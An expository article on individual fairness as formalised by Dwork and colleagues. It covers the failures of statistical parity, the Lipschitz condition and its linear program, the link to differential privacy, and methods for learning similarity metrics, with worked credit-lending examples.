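# Individual fairness in Dwork et al. (2012) and the choice of a target distribution

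## Classifying people and the limits of equal group rates

Individual fairness is the principle that a decision procedure should treat people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) stated the principle mathematically, and much of the later research on fair machine learning builds on or disputes that formulation. Two groups can differ so much that treating similar people similarly leaves the groups with unequal outcomes. Equalizing outcomes then requires choosing a common distribution to map people onto. Dwork and colleagues mapped the protected group onto the rest of the population, but their critics reply that equality alone does not determine that choice.

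### The vendor and the data owner

The running example comes from consumer credit. *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*, a 2010 Wall Street Journal article, reported that Capital One used calculations from a tracking firm called x+1 to decide instantly which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. From a single click, x+1 correctly identified one visitor as a young parent in Colorado Springs who lived on about $50,000 a year. The firm sorted people into 66 groups, including "White Picket Fences", a group of people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000.

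Dwork and colleagues were concerned that this could lead to steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers, but they did not claim to have found it. Capital One said in Fox News' *Online advertisers know all but your name* that visitors were free to explore every product and apply for any card. That answers a charge of refusing people, but it is a weaker defense against a charge of steering, which works through what people see first.

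The framework divides the work between two parties. The vendor, here Capital One, wants people classified and states its preferences as a loss function, which assigns a number to each pairing of a person with an outcome to show how undesirable the vendor finds it. The data owner, here x+1, holds the personal data and chooses the classifier with the lowest average loss among those that meet the fairness requirement. One lender may want customers with good credit and another may want customers with poor credit, but the same fairness requirement applies to both. Dwork and colleagues explain the split by their "fundamental skepticism regarding the vendor". The split still requires trusting the data owner, which in their example is an advertising firm that sells its services to vendors.

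The population consists of the protected group S, which the framework is meant to guard against discrimination, and the remainder T. The invented examples below use 1,000 people, 100 in S and 900 in T.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Dwork and colleagues call ignoring group membership "fairness through blindness". A vendor that does this can still discriminate, because the rest of the data usually contains the same information in another form, called a redundant encoding.

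Many features that each correlate weakly with group membership can together reveal a person's group. Suppose a browsing history yields many independent measurements, each following a bell curve with the same spread in two equally large groups, and the two averages lie a fifth of a standard deviation apart. With one measurement, an analyst can guess a person's group correctly 54% of the time. With 100 measurements the figure is 84%, and with 400 it is 98%. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give a real example of a weak correlation in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning: visits to the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. They explain that if someone removes the group attribute from the training data, the learning algorithm will use other features in its place and produce essentially the same classifier, even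 if nobody intends it. A program that predicts income from DNA will pick up ancestry, because ancestry correlates with income in some countries, and deleting a few genetic markers will not prevent this.

An appendix to the 2011 paper lists six discriminatory practices, four of which rely on group membership or a stand-in for it. In the crudest, a vendor openly tests whether someone belongs to S and gives members a worse outcome. A subtler method tests for membership through a redundant encoding, meaning other data that reveal it. Dwork and colleagues cite an informal study of Facebook, nicknamed "Gaydar", which predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Deleting that information from his own profile would therefore have done little to hide it. In redlining, the best-known practice of this kind, a lender denies or limits services to certain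 neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour.

The remaining practice generalises redlining to any segment of the population in which the proportion of S is higher than in the population as a whole, even if most people there belong to T. Suppose a district holds 60 people from S and 140 from T. A bank that refuses everyone in the district cuts off 60% of S and less than 16% of T, without considering anyone's race.

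### Equal acceptance rates

If controlling the inputs does not work, an auditor can look at the outputs. Statistical parity requires the same distribution of outcomes in every group. When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, this means equal acceptance rates. For example, a lender that accepts 180 of the 900 people in T, or 20%, must accept 20 of the 100 in S. Other names for the condition include demographic parity, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking (*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, 2026). American employment practice has a looser version, the four-fifths rule of thumb. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) write in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that under this rule an employer risks a discrimination claim if one group's hiring rate falls below four fifths of another's. By that standard, a lender that accepts 20%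 of T would have to accept at least 16 of the 100 people in S.

Parity has two advantages. An auditor can check it by counting, without knowing what each person deserved, which is useful because reliable information about that is often scarce. Parity also neutralises redundant encodings. Of the 200 people whom the lender accepts, 20 come from S. That is 10%, the same as the share of S in the population, so knowing that someone got a loan reveals nothing about that person's group. The bank that refused the whole district would fail the test unless it accepted enough people from S elsewhere.

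### How parity can hold while individuals lose out

Dwork and colleagues nevertheless consider parity an inadequate definition of fairness, and they support this with three cases. They give no numbers for these cases, so the numbers here are invented.

In the case that "Fairness Through Awareness" calls reduced utility, the harm comes from the employer's ignorance. The culture of S steers its most talented people into engineering, and the culture of T steers its most talented people into finance. Suppose S has 100 members and T has 900, and half of each group is talented. In S, 50 people train as engineers, 40 of them talented, and 50 go into finance, 10 of them talented. In T, 450 go into finance, 360 of them talented, and 450 go into engineering, 90 of them talented. An employer who knows only the customs of T hires one in five finance graduates at random. This produces 90 hires from T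 and 10 from S, a rate of 10% in both groups. But on average, 72 of the 90 hires from T are talented, compared with 2 of the 10 from S. A talented member of T had a 16% chance of being hired, and a talented member of S had a 4% chance. The employer also loses, because hiring 10 engineers from S instead of 10 finance graduates would have brought in 8 talented people on average. The employer makes this mistake by ignoring group membership, since a finance degree suggests talent in T but not in S.

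The self-fulfilling prophecy requires a worse motive, or at least carelessness. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan. A lender accepts 20% of each group, choosing 180 reliable borrowers from T and deliberately choosing 20 unreliable ones from S. A year later, all the borrowers from T have repaid and none of those from S have, and the lender can cite this record as a reason to stop lending to S. Dwork and colleagues concede that deliberately choosing unreliable borrowers makes no sense for a business. But a milder version can happen without malice. If the lender picks the 20 from S at random, about 10 of them default, which still looks bad beside the full repayment from T.

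They also mention a variant in hiring, where firms under audit make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. Their source is a private communication, which is weak evidence. *Classification* offers a better-documented parallel in the "glass cliff": companies are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executive when the company is already struggling, and then tend to replace them with white men when results are poor. The chapter also points out that a company with less data on one group may make more errors on that group without any ill will. This is probably the most damaging of the three cases, because the bad record becomes training data for the next classifier.

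Parity for S as a whole also doesn't protect subsets of S, which allows subset targeting. For example, an advertiser might show an ad to 20 members of S who are keen on the product and 180 members of T who are not, so that 20% of each group sees it. If half of the keen people and 1% of the others click, the advertiser can expect 10 clicks from S and 1.8 from T. Seeing the ad reveals nothing about which group a person belongs to, but someone who clicks on it has about an 85% chance of being in S.

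Dwork and colleagues also give a grimmer example. Suppose S is a group of 100 people with HIV, 20 of whom have AIDS. If a company refuses those 20 and 180 of the 900 people without HIV, it rejects 20% of each group. It satisfies parity while refusing everyone who has AIDS.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) illustrate the limits of equal group rates with a population split evenly by race and by gender, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women. They propose requiring parity across a very large family of subgroups. Checking a classifier against such a family is computationally hard in the worst case, though standard learning heuristics worked on the real data they tried. No one can require parity for every possible subset, because the people a classifier gets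 wrong are themselves a subset.

This shows that parity is insufficient, but not that it is dispensable. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, finds the case against parity "rather weak" and argues that it has a distinctive role to play. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, points out that two rival group measures, equal error rates and calibration, are no safer from manipulation. Dwork and colleagues object only to parity on its own. Where groups differ a great deal, they impose parity and keep as much similar treatment as it allows. The loan example supports their objection. The reliable borrowers in S resembled those in T, but the lender gave loans only to those in T, and acceptance rates don't show that similar people were treated differently.

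Reverse tokenism, the last entry in the catalogue, abuses such comparisons. Suppose a bank rejects a member of S with a credit score of 700, who complains of discrimination. The bank points to a member of T with a score of 790 whom it also rejected. But the bank may have lent to every other applicant from T with a score above 650 and rejected this excellent customer only so that it could answer such complaints. (Ordinary tokenism means accepting a token member of S, whereas here the token is a rejected member of T.) One rejection among 900 people changes the acceptance rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, so an auditor would never notice it in that rate. The auditor would notice it by comparing the applicant who scored 790 with those who scored 780 or 800.

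### Why the classifier is random

The requirement to treat similar people similarly is hard to satisfy with yes-or-no decisions. If a lender accepts everyone with a score of at least 700, an applicant at 700 gets a loan and a nearly identical applicant at 699 does not. A different cut-off would create the same problem for applicants just above and below it.

Dwork and colleagues therefore use randomised classifiers. A randomised classifier, M, gives each person a probability for each possible outcome, and the data owner draws the outcome according to those probabilities. For example, the chance of a loan might rise by one percentage point for every point of the score, from 0% at 650 to 100% at 750. The applicants at 699 and 700 then have chances of 49% and 50%. Similar treatment means similar probabilities. The Lipschitz condition, the formal core of the framework, limits the gap between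 two people's probabilities to the distance between the people.

Some randomness is almost unavoidable under such a condition. If distances run from 0 to 1, any two people less than 1 apart must get the same decision from a deterministic rule, because their chances of acceptance can only be equal or differ by 1. If a chain of such pairs links the whole population, as it would with credit scores, everyone gets the same decision and the classifier is useless to the vendor.

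Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove a related result for people who can improve their features, with effort, to pass. Suppose the cut-off is a score of 700 and a loan is worth the effort of gaining up to 20 points. Everyone with an initial score of 680 or more gets the loan, and the applicant at 679 does not, so the jump in acceptance moves from 700 to 680 but stays the same size. Effort also jumps at 680, because the applicant there works to gain 20 points and the one at 679 makes no effort. Zuo and Khalili show that a fixed cut-off like this violates individual fairness, however large a gap is permitted per unit of distance. A random cut-off can satisfy it if the probability is not too concentrated around any score. If acceptance chances may differ by at most one percentage point per point of score, the lender has to spread the cut-off over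 at least 100 points.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, object that a randomized classifier may give the same person different answers on different occasions, which offends an intuitive idea of fairness. The objection is stronger for a university place, which somebody applies for once, than for advertisements, which a visitor sees so many of that the probability of being shown one kind becomes the frequency of seeing it.

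It also matters how the lender makes the draw. With a separate draw for each applicant, two people with chances of 50% and 51% get different decisions half the time. Wu and colleagues examine a simple alternative, which is to draw one random number between 0 and 1 for everybody and accept each person whose probability is at least that large. The same two applicants then get different decisions only when the number falls between their probabilities, which happens one time in a hundred. This preserves individual fairness exactly, but only as an average over all possible draws. Once the number is drawn, it acts as an ordinary cut-off, so two people with nearly equal probabilities can still get different decisions. The total number of loans also becomes harder to predict. If all 1,000 applicants had a chance of 50%, the lender would accept either all of them or none.

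## The Lipschitz condition and the optimisation that enforces it

The Lipschitz condition turns similar treatment into an inequality that anyone with the numbers can check, pair by pair. For two people x and y, write Mx and My for the probabilities that the randomised classifier M gives them. The similarity metric d gives the pair a number for how different they are for the task, where 0 means alike. Dwork and colleagues require, for every pair in the population, that

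D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. In words, the treatment of two people may differ by no more than the people do. A pair at distance 0 must get identical chances. A pair far apart may get very different chances but needn't, because the condition caps differences in treatment and never requires any, which is one reason why some critics find it too weak. A great deal also depends on d, which Dwork and colleagues assume that someone else will supply.

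A function is Lipschitz when the distance between any two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs. The multiple here is 1, because a stricter or looser standard can be built into the metric d, where halving every distance makes the rule twice as strict.

### Two ways to measure a difference in treatment

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The more familiar one is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions P and Q:

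D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σₒ |P(o) − Q(o)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. Suppose a lender shows each visitor a gold, standard or basic card. One visitor has chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another has chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so the total variation distance is 0.1. When the only outcomes are acceptance and refusal, the distance is simply the gap between the two chances of acceptance.

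Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a pair of people at distance 1 or more faces no constraint at all. Whoever sets the metric has to fit it to a scale from 0 to 1, with very different people close to 1. The alternative, the relative ℓ∞ metric, has no such ceiling. It compares probabilities by their ratio:

D∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes o, of ln(P(o)/Q(o)) or ln(Q(o)/P(o)).

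In the card example, the largest ratio is 30 to 20, for the basic card, so the distance between the two distributions is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Under this metric, two people at distance d can have chances of any outcome that differ by a factor of up to e^d. This factor is about 1.1 at distance 0.1, 2.7 at distance 1 and 20 at distance 3. Distances above 1 therefore still limit how much the chances can differ, though the limit loosens as the distance grows.

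The two measures also differ on rare outcomes. Chances of 1% and 2% are 0.01 apart in total variation, and so are chances of 50% and 51%. On the relative metric, the first pair is 0.69 apart and the second only 0.02. If the outcome is a fraud investigation, the relative metric is probably closer to what people would complain about. It is also stricter, since total variation distance is never larger than the relative metric. Under the relative metric, if a classifier gives somebody no chance of an outcome, it must also give no chance of it to anyone at a finite distance from that person.

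### The fairness linear program

Many classifiers satisfy the condition, and the data owner looks for the one that costs the vendor least. Let p(x, o) be the probability that M gives person x outcome o, and let L(x, o) be the vendor's loss from that pairing. The problem is then to

minimise the average over all people x of Σₒ p(x, o) · L(x, o)

subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y,

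with p(x, o) ≥ 0 for every person and outcome, and Σₒ p(x, o) = 1 for every person.

The first line is the vendor's expected loss, the second is the Lipschitz condition, and the third makes sure the unknowns are probabilities. The vendor can put any numbers into L, but they appear only in the objective and can't loosen a constraint.

This is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. The losses and distances are known in advance, so the objective is already a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities. The total variation constraint contains absolute values, but a pair of ordinary inequalities can replace each one. For example, |p − q| ≤ 0.1 is equivalent to p − q ≤ 0.1 and q − p ≤ 0.1. With more than two outcomes, adding a variable for each absolute difference makes the constraint linear. The relative metric gives constraints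 of the form p(x, o) ≤ e^d(x,y) · p(y, o), which are linear because e^d(x,y) is a known number.

Standard algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports an advance by OpenAI on one of the big open problems in optimization, whether linear programs can be solved in a polynomial number of arithmetic steps regardless of how many digits the numbers have. Solving the program can still take a long time, because the number of constraints grows with the square of the population. With two outcomes, 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs and require just under a million inequalities, while a million people require about a trillion.

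The optimisation always has a solution. If M gives everybody the same probabilities, D(Mx, My) is 0 for every pair, which satisfies the Lipschitz condition because the distance between x and y is never negative. So at least one classifier satisfies the condition under any metric, and one of those that do has the lowest loss.

An auditor can check an existing classifier by comparing the pairs, without optimising anything. Dwork and colleagues add that the audit can use a metric built from data that was not available to the classifier.

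### Three applicants

Suppose three applicants, a, b and c, are at distances d(a, b) = 0.1, d(b, c) = 0.6 and d(a, c) = 0.7, and D is total variation distance. The vendor loses 2 if it refuses a, 1 if it accepts b and 2 if it accepts c. Without the constraint, it accepts a, refuses the other two and loses nothing. This violates the Lipschitz condition, because a and b are only 0.1 apart but their chances of acceptance are 100% and 0%.

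Write p_a, p_b and p_c for the three chances of acceptance. The vendor's total expected loss is 2(1 − p_a) + p_b + 2p_c. (The program minimises the average, which is a third of this and has the same solution.)

| Classifier | a | b | c | Total loss | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only a | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | No |
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | Yes |
| Accept a one time in ten | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1.8 | Yes |
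| Optimum under the condition | 70% | 60% | 0% | 1.2 | Yes |

The vendor can find the optimum by starting with everyone refused and then raising a's chance. Each unit of extra probability for a reduces the vendor's loss by 2. Up to 10%, b can stay at 0%, so nothing offsets this reduction. Beyond that, b's chance has to rise along with a's, which adds 1 to the loss for each unit. At 70%, the gap between a and c reaches its limit, and c's chance has to rise as well. Each further unit would then add 3 to the loss while reducing it by only 2, so the vendor stops at 70%.

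A constraint binds when it holds with equality. At the optimum the gaps are exactly 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, so all three pairwise constraints bind, and so does the rule that c's chance can't be negative. The constraint on a and c is redundant because the other two already limit their gap to 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The answer would be the same if d(a, c) were 0.9. Such a d would break the triangle inequality, under which the direct distance between two people can't exceed the distance through a third, but Dwork and colleagues don't require this for the basic program.

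Adding up constraints also proves that 1.2 is the lowest possible total loss. The limits p_a − p_b ≤ 0.1 and p_a − p_c ≤ 0.7 together give 2p_a − p_b − p_c ≤ 0.8. The total loss equals 2 − (2p_a − p_b − p_c) + p_c, and p_c can't be negative, so the loss is at least 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. This is an argument by linear programming duality, which Dwork and colleagues use heavily.

Suppose the vendor is biased against b and sets the loss from accepting b at 3 instead of 1. Raising a's chance above 10% then adds more loss than it removes, so the optimum drops to 10%, 0% and 0%. The vendor can still exclude b, but only by rejecting a, the customer it wanted, nine times in ten. This deters practices like the self-fulfilling prophecy, where a lender deliberately picks the wrong people from a group. The deterrent works only if the vendor values somebody close to the person it wants to exclude.

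The choice of D also matters a good deal. If D is the relative metric and the distances stay the same, the optimum is roughly 52%, 48% and 26%, with a total loss of 1.95, which is hardly better for the vendor than refusing everyone. A distance of 0.7 now limits a's chance to twice c's, so the vendor can't accept a often without also accepting c often. Anyone using the relative metric would want to set larger distances.

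### What happens after the draw

In the advertising example, the data owner sorts visitors into segments, and the vendor then decides which card each segment sees. The Lipschitz condition still holds after this second step, called post-processing, even if the vendor's rule is random.

Suppose that "acceptance" in the example means a place in a prime segment, and that the vendor shows its best card to 90% of the prime segment and 20% of everyone else. Applicant a then sees the card with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, and b sees it with probability 62%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7. The vendor's rule cannot widen it, because the rule treats everyone in a segment alike, so a and b differ only in their chances of landing in each segment. The gap stays at 10 points only if the vendor shows the card to everyone in one segment and nobody in the other.

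The guarantee covers a second step only if that step uses nothing except the outcome of the first. It doesn't cover a vendor that also looks at a visitor's postcode, or several classifiers used side by side. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed that classifiers that are fair in isolation don't necessarily form a fair system, and that careful designers can sometimes build a fair system from parts that look unfair. Suppose two people are 0.1 apart, and each of five lenders gives the first a 10% chance of a loan and the second no chance. Every lender meets the condition, but if they draw independently, the first person has a 41% chance of getting at least one loan, while the second still has no chance.

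### Differential privacy as a special case

Before working on fairness, Dwork helped develop differential privacy, a standard for answering questions about a database without exposing the people in it. A mechanism is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. Someone who sees the answer then learns very little about whether a particular person is in the data.

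Differential privacy is a special case of the Lipschitz condition in which databases replace people, answers replace outcomes, D is the relative metric, and d(x, y) is ε times the number of records found in one database but not the other. With ε = 0.1, the probability of any answer can differ by a factor of at most about 1.1 between two databases that differ by one record, and about 2.7 if they differ by ten. If the loss is the distance between the true answer and the released one, the fairness linear program finds the most accurate private mechanism.

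The vendor corresponds to the data analyst in differential privacy. Both want accurate information, the vendor about a person and the analyst about a database, but receive deliberately imprecise information. In privacy, the distance between two databases is the number of records in which they differ. Fairness has no such count to define the distance between two people.

### The exponential mechanism

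The link to privacy is useful in practice because privacy researchers had already found a way to build such mechanisms without solving a huge linear program. The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, uses a single formula. Dwork and colleagues apply it to a setting in which the outcomes are people, so that mapping x to y means treating x as if x were y. The loss is the distance d(x, y) between them. The mechanism maps x to y with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)), so the people nearest x are the most likely results.

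As written, this mechanism does not meet the Lipschitz condition under the relative metric, although Dwork and colleagues state that it does. With the three applicants above, it maps c to c with probability 48.9% and a to c with probability 20.7%. The ratio is 2.36, but the limit for a distance of 0.7 is e^0.7, or 2.01. This happens because replacing a with c changes both the weight in the formula and the total by which the formula divides, and each can contribute a factor of up to e^d. Kleinberg and Ligett (2010), in *Privacy-Compatibility For General Utility Metrics*, prove a guarantee of twice the distance for mechanisms of this form. Halving the exponent, as Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin (2024) do in *Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff*, fixes the problem and lowers the ratio in the example to 1.54. The error affects the constants in the loss bounds but not their general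 form.

The mechanism's loss depends on how crowded the space around each person is. Dwork and colleagues measure this by the doubling dimension, the smallest k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball of people. When people are spread along a line, as when they are compared only by credit score, two half-length intervals cover any interval, so k is 1. Each further independent feature adds roughly one to k.

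If k is bounded and no two people are closer than some fixed minimum, the average loss stays below a constant, however large the population. The number of people within distance r of someone grows at most like a power of r, while the weight of each falls exponentially with distance, so people far away add little to the average loss. Suppose people stand one unit apart along a line. With the halved exponent, the mechanism maps a person to somebody 1.9 units away on average, whether there are a thousand people or a million.

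In the proof by Dwork and colleagues, the constant grows at least exponentially with k, and they left open whether slower growth is possible. They also proved that some growth is unavoidable, since for any large k there are populations with doubling dimension of order k in which every classifier that meets the condition under the relative metric has an average loss at least proportional to k.

If k = 10 and a person x has about 105,000 others within distance 10, all well separated from one another, losses can't all be very small. If they were, each of these people would land near their own position at least half the time. The Lipschitz condition would then force x to land near each of those positions with probability at least ½e^(−10), about 1 in 44,000. The positions don't overlap, so these probabilities would add up to more than 2, which is impossible.

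Boedihardjo and colleagues, who study the same inequality under the name metric privacy, narrowed the gap between exponential and linear growth. For a population that fills a ball in m-dimensional space, they show that the smallest achievable loss grows in proportion to m, up to the size of the ball. This holds for the worst-off person as well as on average. Their general bound depends on how many well-spaced people fit into a neighbourhood, which the doubling dimension limits. Linear growth therefore also follows for other populations of low doubling dimension, as long as the mechanism maps people onto a well-spaced subset of the population rather than onto everyone.

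### New people and many features

The fairness linear program covers only the people on a list. Dwork and colleagues note that if the list is a sample, somebody still has to extend the classifier to everyone else. The Lipschitz condition limits the chances a newcomer can be given. Suppose the newcomer's distances under d are 0.15 from a, 0.05 from b and 0.65 from c, whose chances are 70%, 60% and 0%. The newcomer's chance can then be at most 65%, because of b and c, and at least 55%, because of a and b. If d obeys the triangle inequality, this range is never empty.

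*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this for a decision-maker who sees people one at a time and learns from the results. Its algorithm periodically solves the same linear program for everyone seen so far. It uses the solution to set the chances of acceptance along the boundary between people worth accepting and people worth refusing. It then sets the chances for everyone else as high as the Lipschitz condition allows if they are worth accepting, and as low as it allows if they are not.

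They also work out how much the decision-maker loses by meeting the condition. L is now the largest gap in probability allowed per unit of distance. The best fair rule uses randomness only within 1/L of the boundary, where accepting or refusing makes little difference to the decision-maker. Both the width of this band and the typical loss inside it shrink in proportion to 1/L, so once L is large enough, the total loss falls like 1/L², and doubling L cuts it to about a quarter.

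The optimisation gets harder as the number of features grows. In *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings*, Bullins, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) consider a lender that has a score for every possible combination of m features and wants the closest score that meets the Lipschitz condition, where distance is the largest difference between the two scores at any combination. An algorithm proposes a score, learns how far off it is and which way to adjust it, and tries again. After N such queries, the best algorithm can guarantee an error of about N^(−1/m), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many queries with one feature, four times as many with two and 1,024 times as many with ten. The number grows this quickly because a Lipschitz score can rise and fall separately in every small cell of the feature space, and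 halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 2^m.

Xue and colleagues find the same kind of burden in learning. Without the fairness condition, the total shortfall from the best possible rule after N decisions grows like √N. With the condition, the shortfall from the best fair rule has an additional term of N^((m−2)/(m−1)), where m is the number of features, and this term dominates when m is four or more. For a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, √N is 1,000, while the additional term is 10,000 with four features and about 215,000 with ten. Xue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth when the distance between people is the sum of their differences on each feature. Both results depend on the number of features used in the distance, so a metric that uses only a credit score avoids the problem.

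## Where the similarity metric comes from

The optimisation in the previous section requires a table of distances between people, which somebody has to draw up. Dwork and colleagues say that the metric d should express the ground truth about how alike two people are for the task or, if nobody knows it, the best approximation that society can agree on. They want the metric to be public and open to continual revision, and expect that a regulator will typically impose it or a civil rights organisation will propose it. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

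Dwork and colleagues argue in their defence that many institutions already use metrics without calling them that. Lenders compare credit scores, colleges combine test results with grades, and advertisers assume that people who buy one product in one postcode resemble people who buy another product elsewhere. Dwork and colleagues want institutions to publish these metrics. They also point to AALIM, a cardiology project that finds earlier patients with similar heart sounds, scans and reports, so that a doctor can see what other doctors concluded about them. But AALIM didn't supply a distance that the framework could use, and medicine is probably an easier case than credit.

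Keeping the metric open to revision can require larger changes to people's outcomes than settling on one version would, as Shah (2026) shows in *Elicited Adaptation*. Suppose a lender gives four applicants loan chances of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, and the current metric lets neighbours in this list differ by up to a third. A regulator is considering two stricter versions. One halves the limit between the first two applicants and between the last two, and the other halves it between the middle two. Meeting the first version requires changing chances by up to 17 percentage points, and meeting the second requires changes of up to 8 points. Meeting both until the regulator decides requires changes of up to 25 points. Shah proves that for n people, meeting every candidate standard at once can require changes up to n − 1 times as large as meeting the most demanding one alone.

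### Scores, labels and expert panels

The simplest metric is the difference between two people's credit scores, scaled to between 0 and 1 by dividing by 100, for example. Dwork and colleagues note in a footnote that a credit score looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity, but that this is less obvious when a metric covers several attributes. They expect machine learning to help measure distances within group S or within group T, but comparing a member of S with a member of T may require human insight.

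For those comparisons they suggest metric labelling. The data owner first builds a metric on T and then labels each member of S with the member of T whom that person most resembles. In the earlier example, where the most talented people study engineering in S and finance in T, a talented engineer from S would get a talented finance graduate from T as a label. The engineer's distance from anybody else in T is then the finance graduate's distance from that person. The procedure can apply human judgements consistently across a large group, but people still have to supply those judgements, such as that engineering in S corresponds to finance in T.

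Dwork and colleagues' last proposal is to ask a panel of experts for distances, one pair at a time. A population of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs, so they ask how few queries would give a metric with distortion at most C, meaning that every estimated distance is within a factor C of the true one. They leave this as an open question. If C is 2, a true distance of 0.1 could be estimated as anything from 0.05 to 0.2. With an estimate of 0.2, a lender could give two applicants approval probabilities that differ by 20 percentage points, when the true metric allows only 10. Halving all the estimates would restore the protection, but it would give the lender less freedom to treat applicants differently.

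### Learning distances from an arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, aims to reduce the number of demanding queries needed to learn a similarity metric. The method relies on a human arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field, has no explicit biases and can recognise similar cases without stating a rule. The arbiter judges whether a is closer to b or to c in a triplet query, and gives a distance between 0 and 1 in a distance query. Few people are used to giving such numbers consistently, so Ilvento replaces as many distance queries as possible with triplet queries.

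The basic version assumes one arbiter, or several who always agree. It assumes that the arbiter's answers are exact and never change, and that the distances the arbiter gives are consistent with the triplet answers. The method also needs the triangle inequality, which the basic linear program does not require.

Ilvento starts from an asymmetry in the Lipschitz condition. If an estimate puts two people too close together, the classifier treats them more alike than the true metric requires. This may make the classifier less useful to the vendor, but it doesn't violate the condition. Only overestimates can lead to violations, so Ilvento looks for a submetric, an estimate that never exceeds the true distance by more than a small margin α.

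One way to get an underestimate is to pick a reference person r, whom Ilvento calls a representative. If x is 0.1 from r and y is 0.5 from r, the triangle inequality puts x and y at least 0.4 apart. In general,

d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y).

So the data owner only needs everybody's distance from r, and can approximate these distances in three steps:

1. Rank everyone by distance from r, using triplet queries that ask whether r is closer to one person or another. For 1,000 people this takes about 9,000 queries.
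2. Ask for the distances of the first and last person in the ranking. If they differ by more than α, split the ranking in half and repeat this step for each half.
3. When the two ends of a stretch differ by α or less, give everyone in it the distance of its first member.

Suppose eight people are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58 from r, and α is 0.1. The first and last distances differ by 0.48, which is more than α, so the data owner splits the ranking into two groups of four. Within each group, the first and last distances differ by only 0.08, so the data owner assigns 0.10 to everyone in the first group and 0.50 to everyone in the second. This takes four distance queries instead of eight. The estimated distance between the fourth and fifth people is now 0.40, but their distances from r differ by only 0.32. The estimate may be up to 0.08 too high, which is less than α. Subtracting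 α from every estimate, and replacing any negative result with 0, removes the overestimates.

Ilvento bounds the number of distance queries by a constant times the larger of 1/α and log N, where N is the number of people. This bound looks too low. If the ranking contains about 1/α large jumps in distance, the data owner has to find each one by binary search, and these searches share only their first few steps, so the total can grow like the product of 1/α and log N. For a large population, this is still far fewer than one query per person.

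A single representative r can greatly underestimate distances. Two people who are both 0.5 from r get an estimated distance of 0, but they could be as much as 1 apart. Using several representatives and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces this error. No estimate exceeds the true distance by more than α, so the largest one doesn't either. Ilvento proves that a random set of representatives preserves many of the distances if enough people have many close neighbours.

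In one of Ilvento's illustrations, 31% of people each have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1. To be 95% sure of the result, the data owner would need 156 representatives, and the result would still guarantee nothing unless more than 48% of all pairs were at least 0.6 apart. Ranking 1,000 people by their distance from each of 156 representatives would take 1.4 million triplet queries, nearly three times the number of pairs of people. Ilvento calls these guarantees conservative and suggests that choosing the representatives less randomly would help.

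No arbiter could answer that many questions, so in practice the data owner has to question the arbiter about a sample of people and extend the answers to everyone else. For this step, Ilvento also assumes that each representative has a few distance thresholds, such as 0.25 and 0.5, for which a learning algorithm can predict from a new person's data whether that person is within that distance of the representative. Combining these predictions gives a rough distance from each representative.

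The guarantee is weaker for new people. With high probability, the estimate exceeds the true distance by more than the margin for at most a small fraction of pairs. The Lipschitz condition is supposed to cover every pair, but if the fraction is 1%, about 5,000 pairs among 1,000 people could lose their protection, and nobody would know which ones. Ilvento also gets similar results, with larger errors, for a more realistic arbiter, who may call a comparison too close to decide and may give slightly wrong distances.

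Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use no distance queries and allow for mistakes by the experts. They assume that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance, a straight-line distance that weights features and combinations of features differently. They also assume that experts make fewer mistakes when the difference in squared distance is larger. If the squared distances from i to j and from i to k differ by 1, an expert picks the closer person 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Their algorithm first estimates the weights, then adjusts them step by step to fit the experts' answers better. After enough steps, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data.

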